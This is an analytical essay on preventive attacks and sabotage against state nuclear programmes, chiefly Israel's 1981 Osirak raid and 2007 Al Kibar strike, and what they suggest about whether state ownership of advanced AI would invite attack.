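# Attacks on state nuclear programmes as precedents for attacks on state-held AI

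## Preventive attack, and the ways state ownership could invite it

Since the 1940s, states have bombed and sabotaged nuclear facilities in other countries to keep a rival from building an atomic bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written around 2012, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. He also listed many cases in which a government considered an attack but held back. The best-known attacks are Israel's air raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and Iran's nuclear sites were openly bombed in 2025 and 2026.

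Writers on AI policy now treat these attacks as precedents. Advanced AI might give one state a large military advantage over another, as nuclear weapons would, and a state that expects to fall behind might attack before its rival gains that advantage. Governments may also come to own or guard the leading AI systems, as they did with nuclear programmes. Whether that would put the systems in more danger depends on whether states attacked nuclear sites because a rival government owned them, or for some other reason that usually goes along with government ownership.

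### Prevention, pre-emption, sabotage and strikes

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes the two by motive. A state pre-empts because it wants to strike first rather than second, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967, whereas it attacks preventively because it wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. The study's classic example of a preventive attack is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor.

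Official usage often blurs pre-emption and prevention. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for both, although under international law a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence and a preventive one usually does not. Some legal scholars have proposed a looser rule that would let a state attack if it was about to lose its last chance to forestall the threat. As of 2006, that proposal had not been widely accepted.

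According to *Striking First*, the decision to attack depends on how certain it is that the enemy will attack and on how much the attacker gains by moving early. In a preventive attack that certainty is usually low, because the rival may abandon the project, or finish it and never use the result. The gain from moving early therefore has to look very large, and a rival's first nuclear weapon is one of the few things that can make it look large enough.

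RAND calls attacks made during an ongoing war "operational preemption". Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The attackers were already at war and had already faced most of the political consequences of using force, so these raids are weaker evidence about what would lead a state at peace to attack.

Attackers also use different means. A strike is an attack with bombs, missiles or drones, and the attacker may admit it or deny it. Sabotage is covert damage to equipment, software, supplies or staff, usually without any admission. Military lawyers use the term sabotage more narrowly, for destruction by people operating behind enemy lines, as the Lieber Institute's *Intelligence Wars* notes. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define it more broadly, as getting inside an organisation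 and making its ordinary breakdowns and quarrels worse. They consider sabotage weak on its own, since a determined state can replace faulty parts and find other suppliers. They also observe that both public and private bodies are vulnerable to it. A nuclear programme buys many of its specialised parts abroad, so a saboteur may damage them while a private supplier still has them.

### The two routes to a bomb

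A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, so that the reaction sustains itself. In practice, the material is plutonium-239 or uranium-235. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), judged that making this material is the hardest part of building a bomb and identified the plants that make it as the main chokepoints. A chokepoint is a part of a programme that is hard to replace and whose loss halts the rest. Weapon design is a poorer target because its basic principles have been widely known for decades, and engineers can do much of the work out of sight while they wait for the material.

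The plutonium route starts in a reactor. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, and some of it captures neutrons from the chain reaction and turns, in steps, into plutonium-239. To get good weapons material, operators remove the fuel early, perhaps after a few weeks, before too much of the heavier plutonium isotopes builds up. The spent fuel is highly radioactive. Workers at a separate reprocessing plant have to dissolve it in nitric acid and extract the plutonium chemically, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes.

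A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time makes about 10 kg a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what one bomb requires. A single modest reactor is therefore enough for a small arsenal, and it also gives an attacker a single target. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint when Israel attacked, and that neither was close to having a weapon.

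The uranium route does not need a reactor. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly heavier uranium-238 from the uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many of them in cascades, with each stage passing richer gas to the next. Uranium is usually called low-enriched below 20 per cent uranium-235 and highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, a dividing line that the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* also gives. Weapons-grade usually means above 90 per cent.

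The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, estimates that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade material. By then, the plant has already removed nearly all the unwanted uranium-238. Each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 142 kg of uranium-238 in natural uranium, 4 kg at 20 per cent enrichment, and about 0.1 kg at 90 per cent.

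The enrichment plant is the obvious chokepoint on this route, but a government can build more than one. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that advanced centrifuge plants could be small, efficient and very hard to detect from a distance. An attacker may then have to look for the plant that makes the gas, the imported components, the stock of uranium already enriched, or the engineers. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have had to destroy to set the programme back significantly.

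Both routes depend on dual-use equipment, which has civilian and military uses. The centrifuges that make power-station fuel can make bomb material if their operators rearrange them. India used a civilian research reactor supplied by Canada to prepare for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

### What an AI developer holds

Like a nuclear programme, an AI developer has assets that a rival might want to destroy, disable or steal. The most discussed are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. Others are the specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the power and cooling they need. The developer also has its staff, code, training procedures and unpublished knowledge of what works and what fails.

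A data centre is the closest AI equivalent to a reactor or an enrichment plant. It is expensive, fixed in one place and slow to replace, and its civilian and military uses look much the same from outside. AI methods are more like bomb designs, because they spread through people and publications, and an air raid cannot undo that spread.

Weights have no good nuclear counterpart because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied. Bombing a data centre leaves every copy held elsewhere intact. The owner loses computing capacity, and with it the ability to train the next model on time or run the current one at scale. Timing matters a great deal to an attacker, since bombing a data centre before a training run finishes could deprive the rival of the model, while bombing it a week after the run finishes might destroy only the building.

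### Ownership, custody and use

The question of whether "state-held" AI would attract attack conflates ownership, custody and use, which can vary independently. State ownership means that a government or government body holds legal title. State custody means that the state physically controls and guards the asset, whoever holds the title. Use is what the asset does and for whom.

Plutonium has been owned in one country while held in another. In the early 1990s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, reprocessing plants in France and Britain stored plutonium that belonged to foreign customers. Most of it was due to go back to countries without nuclear weapons, including Japan. It was meant for reactor fuel but could also have been used in a bomb.

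AI allows the same combinations. A company could keep ownership of its model weights while soldiers guard the building that holds them. An army could rely on a commercial model that it neither owns nor holds. A government could own a model outright and use it for tax records. An attacker worried about its own safety has good reason to care about the army's use of the commercial model and little reason to care about the tax records, and it would learn little from knowing who owns either model. If ownership matters to an attacker, it is probably because of what tends to come with it.

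### How state ownership could invite attack

State ownership can make an AI project look military. Outsiders can seldom be sure what a dual-use plant is for, and Fuhrmann argues that states with a history of conflict assume the worst of each other. Government ownership might strengthen that assumption, because governments have armies. But governments also own power stations and universities, so ownership alone is weak evidence of military purpose. A suspicious rival may not believe a civilian label either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under IAEA inspection.

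State ownership could also concentrate the assets. A government that took over an AI developer might well move its weights, chips and senior staff to a few guarded sites, creating the kind of chokepoint that made Iraq and Syria easy targets. This danger comes from how the assets are held, which is partly a matter of choice. A government can disperse its assets, as Iraq did before 1991 when it built several enrichment facilities, some of them redundant, and a private developer may put its chips in one enormous data centre because that is cheaper.

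A government installation may seem a fairer target than a company's offices. *Striking First* treats the political damage to an attacker as depending partly on how legitimate the attack seems, and an attacker might expect less outrage over a state laboratory than over a business with civilian customers. (Whether the attack is legal under the law of war depends instead on whether the site is a military objective.) There is little evidence that state ownership would invite attack in this way. Fuhrmann reports that India refrained from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly for fear of international condemnation, even though Kahuta was a state plant. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) studied every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck or seriously considered striking another's nuclear facilities, and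 their results go against the idea that fear of condemnation deters attackers. If condemnation seldom deters attackers, seeming a fairer target does not make a site much more likely to be attacked.

The evidence is much stronger that a tie to a hostile government invites attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. In his later chapter, Fuhrmann names past violent conflict and authoritarian rule as the main sources of that fear. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, in part because the two countries had not fought a major war. State ownership makes such a tie formal and hard to deny, but does not create it. A rival may fear a private company nearly as much as a state-owned one if a hostile government can order the company to hand over its model at short notice.

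### How state ownership could deter attack

Governments can guard things better than companies can because they have air defences, deep tunnels, counter-intelligence services and legal powers to enforce secrecy. These advantages should help most against sabotage, which depends on the victim not noticing the intrusion. Rovner and colleagues expect saboteurs to struggle against alert defenders. They add that heavy security can also harm a project, because the hunt for a saboteur can turn colleagues against each other and slow the work.

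An attack on state property is also an attack on the state, which makes a military response more likely. The United States held back from bombing Chinese nuclear sites in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, in part because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Fuhrmann and Kreps, however, found little sign that the prospect of retaliation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. These findings may be compatible, because Fuhrmann and Kreps's data include strikes that a government seriously considered and then dropped. The data may therefore be better evidence of why governments consider attacks than of why they decide against them. Attacking a company's data centre could also bring a military response, since most governments would regard the bombing of any building on their soil as an attack on the country.

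### Would a rival have attacked the same thing in private hands?

We can test whether state ownership caused an attack by asking whether the attack would still have happened if the same reactor or model had been privately owned. The country, its quarrel with the neighbour and the use that the attacker fears must all stay the same. If the attack would still have happened, ownership did not cause it.

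Nuclear history is a poor test of whether state ownership invites attack, because almost every weapons programme was a state programme. Cost is one reason. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that producing the material for even a minimal programme would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a full-scale secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much as an effort to make one or two bombs. There is no private bomb programme to compare with Iraq's or Syria's. Since governments owned both the programmes that rivals attacked and those they left alone, ownership cannot explain why some were attacked and others were not. It might still have been a necessary condition for attack, but we cannot tell from the weapons programmes alone.

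State programmes that nobody attacked, such as Algeria's, can help show whether government ownership is enough to bring an attack. Privately owned plants and suppliers can help show whether private ownership gives any protection. For example, a company, Norsk Hydro, ran the Norwegian heavy-water plant that the Allies attacked repeatedly from 1942 because Germany's reactor research depended on it. The data centres bombed in the 2026 Iran war are the closest of these partial comparisons to the AI case because they were computing facilities.

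The last two come from ongoing wars, when an attacker has many reasons to hit a building and less to lose. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr, for example, were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. The bombing of a private plant in such a campaign is good evidence that private ownership does not protect a plant in wartime, but much weaker evidence about whether it would protect one from a preventive attack in peacetime.

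## Osirak, 1979–1981

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in June 1981 is a clearer case of preventive attack than a wartime raid, because Israel and Iraq were not fighting each other at the time. Osirak also offers a partial test of whether private ownership protects a target, because saboteurs blew up parts of the reactor in 1979 while a French manufacturer still had them.

### The reactor that France sold

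Iraq got its first nuclear reactor, a research model, from the Soviet Union in 1968. It then joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraqi officials were considering a bomb as early as 1971 because they feared that Israel had one. Around the end of 1974 they opened talks with France and asked for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year.

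France would not supply one, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor and a smaller companion. The larger reactor followed a French design called Osiris, which engineers use to test how materials withstand radiation. The French combined that name with Iraq's to get "Osirak". Sources usually give its power as 70 megawatts, but Reiter notes that, as built, it could have run at only 40.

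The contract also gave Iraq fuel enriched to 93 per cent uranium-235, which is weapons-grade. France delivered about 12 kg in 1980, a little over half the amount needed for a bomb by the measure Reiter uses. By then French engineers had developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 per cent and useless for a bomb. Iraq refused it, and France kept to the original terms largely because Caramel was not yet on the market.

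In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". He later maintained that the programme was peaceful.

### A bomb in La Seyne and a killing in Paris

On 6 April 1979, saboteurs set off explosives at the manufacturer's works in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and damaged the cores of both reactors as they awaited shipment. (Reiter puts the works near Toulouse, probably confusing it with Toulon.) Reiter attributes the explosion to Israeli agents, citing the memoirs of two Iraqi scientists, Khidhir Hamza and Mahdi Obeidi, who could have known about it only at second hand. Other writers also blame the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

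The project continued after the explosion, but the attack led France to add a contract clause that put French staff on site to supervise the reactor for ten years. If Israel planted the bomb, it made the reactor harder to misuse in a way it had probably not planned.

In June 1980, in a Paris hotel, an unknown killer murdered Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist and a leading figure in the Iraqi programme. Two Iraqi engineers died on trips to Europe soon afterwards. Reiter says that Israeli agents may have been responsible. Saddam, by then president, gave his senior scientists cash and cars to keep up their morale, and the work continued. According to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, the head of the Mossad told Prime Minister Menachem Begin in October 1980 that killings and sabotage could not end the programme and that only an air strike would. Rovner and colleagues likewise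 consider sabotage weak against a determined state.

### Iran's raid and Israel's decision

On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, two Iranian F-4 jets bombed the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad, where the French were building the reactor. The Iranians feared the reactor might already contain fuel, so the pilots avoided its dome and hit the control room and nearby buildings. Work stopped for about three months. Most of the French and Italian technicians left, and some returned in February 1981 to repair the damage.

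Iran had reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, but it was also bombing economic targets in Iraq. Two other Iranian jets hit Baghdad's main power station at the same time and cut off most of the city's electricity for nearly two days. The raid is therefore weak evidence of whether Iran would have attacked the reactor in peacetime.

The bombing affected the later argument about inspections. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the bombed building was unsafe, and critics of the agency took this as proof that Iraq could shut inspectors out whenever it liked. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site with access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

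Israel's cabinet approved an air strike in October 1980 by ten votes to six. The head of military intelligence thought Iraq needed five to ten years to make enough material for a bomb and wanted to keep looking for other ways to stop it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin worked from a worst case of one or two years. The political scientist Karl Mueller found that supporters and opponents of a strike disagreed mainly over how much it would harm Israel diplomatically. The opponents, who included a large minority of ministers, worried above all about the new peace with Egypt and relations with France.

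Politics also delayed the raid. The opposition leader, Shimon Peres, said he had objected to an earlier date, 10 May, because France was holding its presidential election that day, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*.

### The strike of 7 June 1981

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, flew low across Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Each F-16 carried two unguided 2,000-pound (about 900 kg) bombs. *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor*, Brooke Kroeger's news agency report from the following week, repeats a claim by American sources that the jets refuelled in the air. According to other accounts, they carried extra fuel tanks and dropped them over the desert.

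The attack took less than two minutes. At least eight of the sixteen bombs hit the dome of the larger reactor. They wrecked the reactor before it ever ran, along with a hall beneath it where Iraq might also have made some plutonium. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died.

Iraq still had the 12 kg of French uranium after the attack, and in 1990 it planned to use it in a hurried attempt at a bomb. It also kept its Soviet reactor, which Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, described to the UN Security Council as a research model running on fuel enriched to as much as 80 per cent.

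### Israel's reasons

Israel announced the raid the next day and explained it in a statement, which its ambassador circulated at the UN Security Council as *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). The government claimed that Osirak, despite its civilian label, was designed to make atomic bombs for use against Israel, and that Saddam was a tyrant who would not hesitate to launch them at Israeli cities. It said it had to act before the reactor started up in July or September. After that, it argued, a raid would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, so no Israeli government could order one.

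State ownership is not on the list. Israel closed by pledging not to "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction", and it repeatedly cited Iraq's hostility. A few days later, when Washington held back some aircraft in protest, the Israel Foreign Ministry (1981) replied that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused to sign an armistice. At a press conference, Begin spoke of preventing "another Holocaust" (Time, *Attack – and Fallout*).

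Israel's private explanations were cruder but the same in substance, and concerned who would have the bomb. In a letter of 10 June, since published by the Wilson Center, Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff, told South Africa's defence minister that Israel would not let "these crazy Arabs" have nuclear weapons. Asked whether Libya's planned nuclear plant might be next, Begin said that Israel would deal with one lunatic at a time.

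In The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid*, a lawyer argued that Iraq was in a state of war with Israel, so Israel could bomb any installation that might help the Iraqi war effort, just as a country at war may bomb an enemy's ordinary power station. This argument also left out ownership. Under its reasoning, a privately owned power station would be as fair a target as a public one.

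Some of the factual claims were weak. Israel said that Saddam had announced the reactor was for use against Israel alone. In a letter of 19 June from 10 Downing Street (1981), the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote that he did not appear to have said this. The supposed source was an editorial in the Iraqi newspaper *Al-Jumhuriyah*, which had described the reactor as a danger to Israel while summarising what Israelis themselves believed. The Israeli Foreign Ministry told its missions to stop using the quotation, according to press reports relayed in JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel’s Election Politics*. (Saddam's remark of 1975 would have served Israel better.)

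Thatcher mentioned state ownership of the newspaper, but not of the reactor. Her correspondents had said the quotation came from a state-owned paper, presumably so that it would pass for official policy. This is a small example of how government ownership can lead outsiders to read hostile intent into something.

The deadline was doubtful too. French technicians did not expect the reactor to start until the end of 1981. Warren Donnelly, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, thought it very unlikely that bombing a running reactor with conventional weapons would have caused lethal radiation exposure in Baghdad. But if Begin's government believed in the deadline, that explains why it attacked in June instead of waiting to see what Iraq would do with the reactor.

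### Resolution 487 and the American response

The UN Security Council responded on 19 June with *Resolution 487 (1981)*. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for it. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations" and called on Israel to refrain from any more such attacks or threats. It considered the raid a serious threat to the whole IAEA inspection system, since Iraq had accepted inspection and the agency had found nothing wrong. It also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, urged Israel to open its own facilities to the IAEA, and held that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress".

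The resolution contained no sanctions and no means of enforcing redress. In November the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* recorded Israel's refusal to comply. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel but voted down a proposal to expel it. Israel agreed to compensate the family of the dead French technician, but Iraq's prime minister was still asking for payment for the reactor in 2009.

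American officials considered harsher measures than they took. Israeli diplomats reported in the Israel Foreign Ministry's *Telegram from Washington Embassy to Foreign Office* (1981) that a Pentagon paper listed cuts in economic aid and a halt to military sales among the options. President Reagan suspended the delivery of four F-16s because Israel might have broken American law by using American-built planes for the raid, but he lifted the suspension two months later. His administration also blocked punitive action at the UN.

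The American embassy in Tel Aviv thought Washington bore some responsibility for the attack. In a cable of 9 June (National Security Archive, 1981), it reported that talks with Begin about the reactor had lapsed after December and that neither side had pressed to resume them, which may have contributed to his decision.

The ministers who voted against the raid had overestimated how much it would harm Israel. Israel was formally condemned and received some aircraft after a short delay, but its peace with Egypt held. A later Israeli government could reasonably conclude that the consequences of another raid would be tolerable.

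### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

Many politicians have credited the raid with keeping Iraq from having nuclear weapons in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait. Dick Cheney, US defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

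Reiter disputes this, and begins with how little plutonium the reactor could have made. The usual rule of one gram a day per megawatt gives about 25 kg a year for a 70-megawatt reactor that never stops. That is also the figure used by Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the best defender of the raid. But the rule suits reactors that burn natural uranium, and Osirak's highly enriched fuel contained very little uranium-238 to turn into plutonium. Iraq would have had to put extra natural uranium into the core, or pack it around the outside as a "blanket". The estimates that Reiter collected are mostly far lower than Tamsett's:

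| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | about 1 kg, or up to 10 kg with a blanket |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg |
| France | about 4 kg |
| Israel | about 8 kg |
| Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg |

If a bomb takes 8 kg, the reactor could have made one bomb a year by Israel's figure and one every eight years by the CIA's lower figure. Any neighbour that believed a reactor could make a bomb every year would be alarmed, so Israel's estimate is consistent with its fear even if the estimate was wrong.

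Reiter also argues that Iraq could hardly have made the plutonium in secret. Making enough for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods, each about a metre long, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and the IAEA planned visits as often as every two weeks. Making extra plutonium would also have used extra fuel, and France could have cut off the supply as soon as it noticed. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics answered that Iraq could have done the work between visits or blacked out the cameras under the pretext of war. Their objection about the cameras was reasonable, because Iraq and the IAEA had not yet settled the detailed inspection rules for the reactor, and Reiter's argument relies partly on rules he expects they would have agreed. The need for French fuel is a stronger part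 of his case, since Iraq could not have avoided it by deceiving an inspector.

In September 1981, after the attack, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, who had been in detention since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was destroyed while Iraq expanded a hidden programme elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and scatter their plants, and to build them with walls that would blow out under bombing but leave the frame standing, so that the buildings could be repaired quickly.

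Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Both pairs of figures come from Iraqi participants, Hamza in a 2003 CNN interview and Jafar in his memoir. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written with Hamza came to think that he exaggerated, although former American officials defended him. The later figures also follow a decade that included most of the war with Iran, so the raid cannot account for all of the growth. The growth itself is easier to believe than the exact numbers, since other Iraqi scientists also describe a much larger effort after 1981.

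Most of this effort went into enriching uranium. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough material for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Tamsett takes Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid worked, because it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to a slower technology. Reiter answers that Iraq had not yet solved several bomb design problems that would have delayed it with either material.

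Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, as Tamsett says, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite great waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Hamza, whose account Reiter follows, says Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb before the raid, in December 1979. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel attacked a capability that Iraq might one day have misused, and the attack led Iraq to start a weapons programme.

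Iraqi scientists had an obvious motive to describe their bomb as an answer to Israel, so their word alone doesn't establish when the programme began. But there is good evidence against a 15-year delay. Without the raid, Iraq would have had a reactor that was poorly suited to making plutonium, that foreigners watched every day, and that ran on fuel France could withhold. After the raid, Iraq had a large secret programme, which ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Kreps and Fuhrmann found in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) that peacetime attacks as a group have caused only a modest delay. The attack on Osirak may have caused no delay, and may even have sped up Iraq's programme.

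### The French works and the Iraqi reactor

If Israel was behind the explosion in La Seyne, it attacked a French company's works, in a country it was not fighting, for the same reason that it later bombed Tuwaitha. Being on private premises did not protect the reactor cores once the attackers knew where the cores were going. The location did affect the method. Israel could bomb Iraq from the air and survive the consequences, but it could not bomb France, so an attack there had to be covert. The case only partly tests whether private ownership protects a target, because the company was filling an order for the Iraqi government and nobody seems to have worried about what the company itself might do with a reactor core.

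If a private Iraqi firm had owned Osirak, with the same design, fuel and start-up date, Saddam could still have seized the reactor or told the owners what to make. Every reason Israel gave in its announcement of 8 June would still have applied, so it is hard to believe that private ownership would have saved the reactor. Admittedly, no private Iraqi firm could have bought one, because the sale depended on the government's money and its agreements with France. In that sense, state ownership helped Iraq acquire a reactor that Israel considered worth bombing.

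State ownership alone was not enough to provoke an attack. Saddam Hussein's government also owned a Soviet-built reactor, which Israel did not attack in 1981. France's Osiris reactor, the model for Osirak, belonged to a state body too, but it did not alarm Israel in the same way because France was not an enemy.

Iraq did not have sole custody of Osirak, because foreign staff worked inside it every day. In its announcement, Israel mentioned the 100 to 150 foreign experts only to explain why the pilots had attacked on a Sunday, when it assumed the experts would be away. Begin's government attacked because of what Saddam might do with the reactor later, despite its civilian status and foreign supervisors.

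## Al Kibar, 2007

Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor in the desert near Al Kibar, beside the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Foreign technicians and inspectors had been able to watch Iraq's reactor, but they had no such access in Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor early on 6 September 2007, shortly before it could have started up. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Bashar al-Assad's government never admitted that it had built a reactor.

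### How American officials identified the reactor

American intelligence officials explained their evidence to reporters in April 2008, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). In 2001 they began collecting information about contacts between senior Syrians and North Korean nuclear specialists, and older material suggested the contacts went back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor, searched satellite images of the region, and found a large building they could not explain.

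The building at Al Kibar did not look like a reactor from the outside. Analysts could see no cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electricity supply. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise the building's shape, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon below.

In the spring of 2007 the Americans acquired dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during its construction. They would not say who took the photographs or how they got them. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite pictures to confirm that both showed the same building. The photographs showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and, in the top of the vessel, rows of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. The tubes were arranged much like those at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium.

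Both reactors were of a type that uses graphite to slow neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry away heat. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium, so its owner does not need an enrichment plant. No power lines left the Syrian building, and the design was poorly suited to research, so the officials concluded that Syria wanted it for plutonium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) later put the reactor's power at 25 megawatts of heat or more. By the gram-a-day rule, which suits reactors that burn natural uranium, running at 25 megawatts for 90 per cent of the time would have produced about 8 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

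The officials also argued that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, an old British power station, and had long been available, so Syria might have managed without North Korean help. The officials also pointed to several visits to Syria by senior Yongbyon staff before construction began in 2001, North Korean purchases of equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, and a cargo sent from North Korea, probably to Al Kibar, in 2006. One photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. It was undated, but a car behind them had Syrian number plates. The officials released no picture of North Koreans at the reactor. They thought North Korea had helped for cash and that the reactor was for Syria's own use.

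### The missing reprocessing plant

Syria would have needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Yongbyon has one next to its reactor, but the officials said there was none in the region of Al Kibar, and they would not say whether Syria had one elsewhere. When a reporter pressed the point, one of them agreed that the project "makes no sense without that". They could not say where Syria would get its uranium either, and they had found no sign of work on a bomb design. They gave a separate level of confidence for each of their claims:

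| Claim | Confidence at the time of the raid |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising after the raid |
| Syria meant the plutonium for a weapons programme | Low |

Although the officials gave the last claim a low-confidence rating, they had told President George W. Bush that they believed it, because they could think of no other use for the reactor. They rated it low because they had reached it by ruling out the alternatives, with little direct evidence. One official said that the agencies had learned from "previous experience" to separate evidence from assessment, presumably a reference to the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Syria cited those claims when it disputed the American account, according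 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation.

Some of the missing parts of Syria's programme came to light in 2026, after rebels had overthrown Assad and the new government had let inspectors in. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report that lists a fuel fabrication plant and about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets*. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria probably had enough to start its own. The source of the uranium is still unclear, and Britain asked for further updates on it in *Syria*, its statement to the IAEA's board (Farrey, 2026).

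The IAEA also linked one of the related sites to "planned reprocessing activities". Al Majalla notes that the agency does not say Syria ever ran a reprocessing plant or separated any plutonium. The Americans may have found no plant because Syria had not built one yet. In that case, Syria was further from a bomb in 2007 than the nearly finished reactor suggested. The reactor would have had to run for months before it produced spent fuel worth reprocessing, and Syria would still have needed a plant to reprocess it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the design very efficient for making weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged" (ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

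### Bush's refusal and Israel's decision

Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. They had low confidence that it did. Dick Cheney, by then vice-president, argued for an American strike, but by his own account none of Bush's other advisers agreed with him.

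Bush preferred diplomacy backed by a threat of force. The officials at the 2008 briefing said the aim was to have the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled before it started operating. Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence and wanted faster action. The officials said Israel neither asked for American approval nor received it. The two countries had shared intelligence about the reactor, but the Americans said they had not helped Israel to target it.

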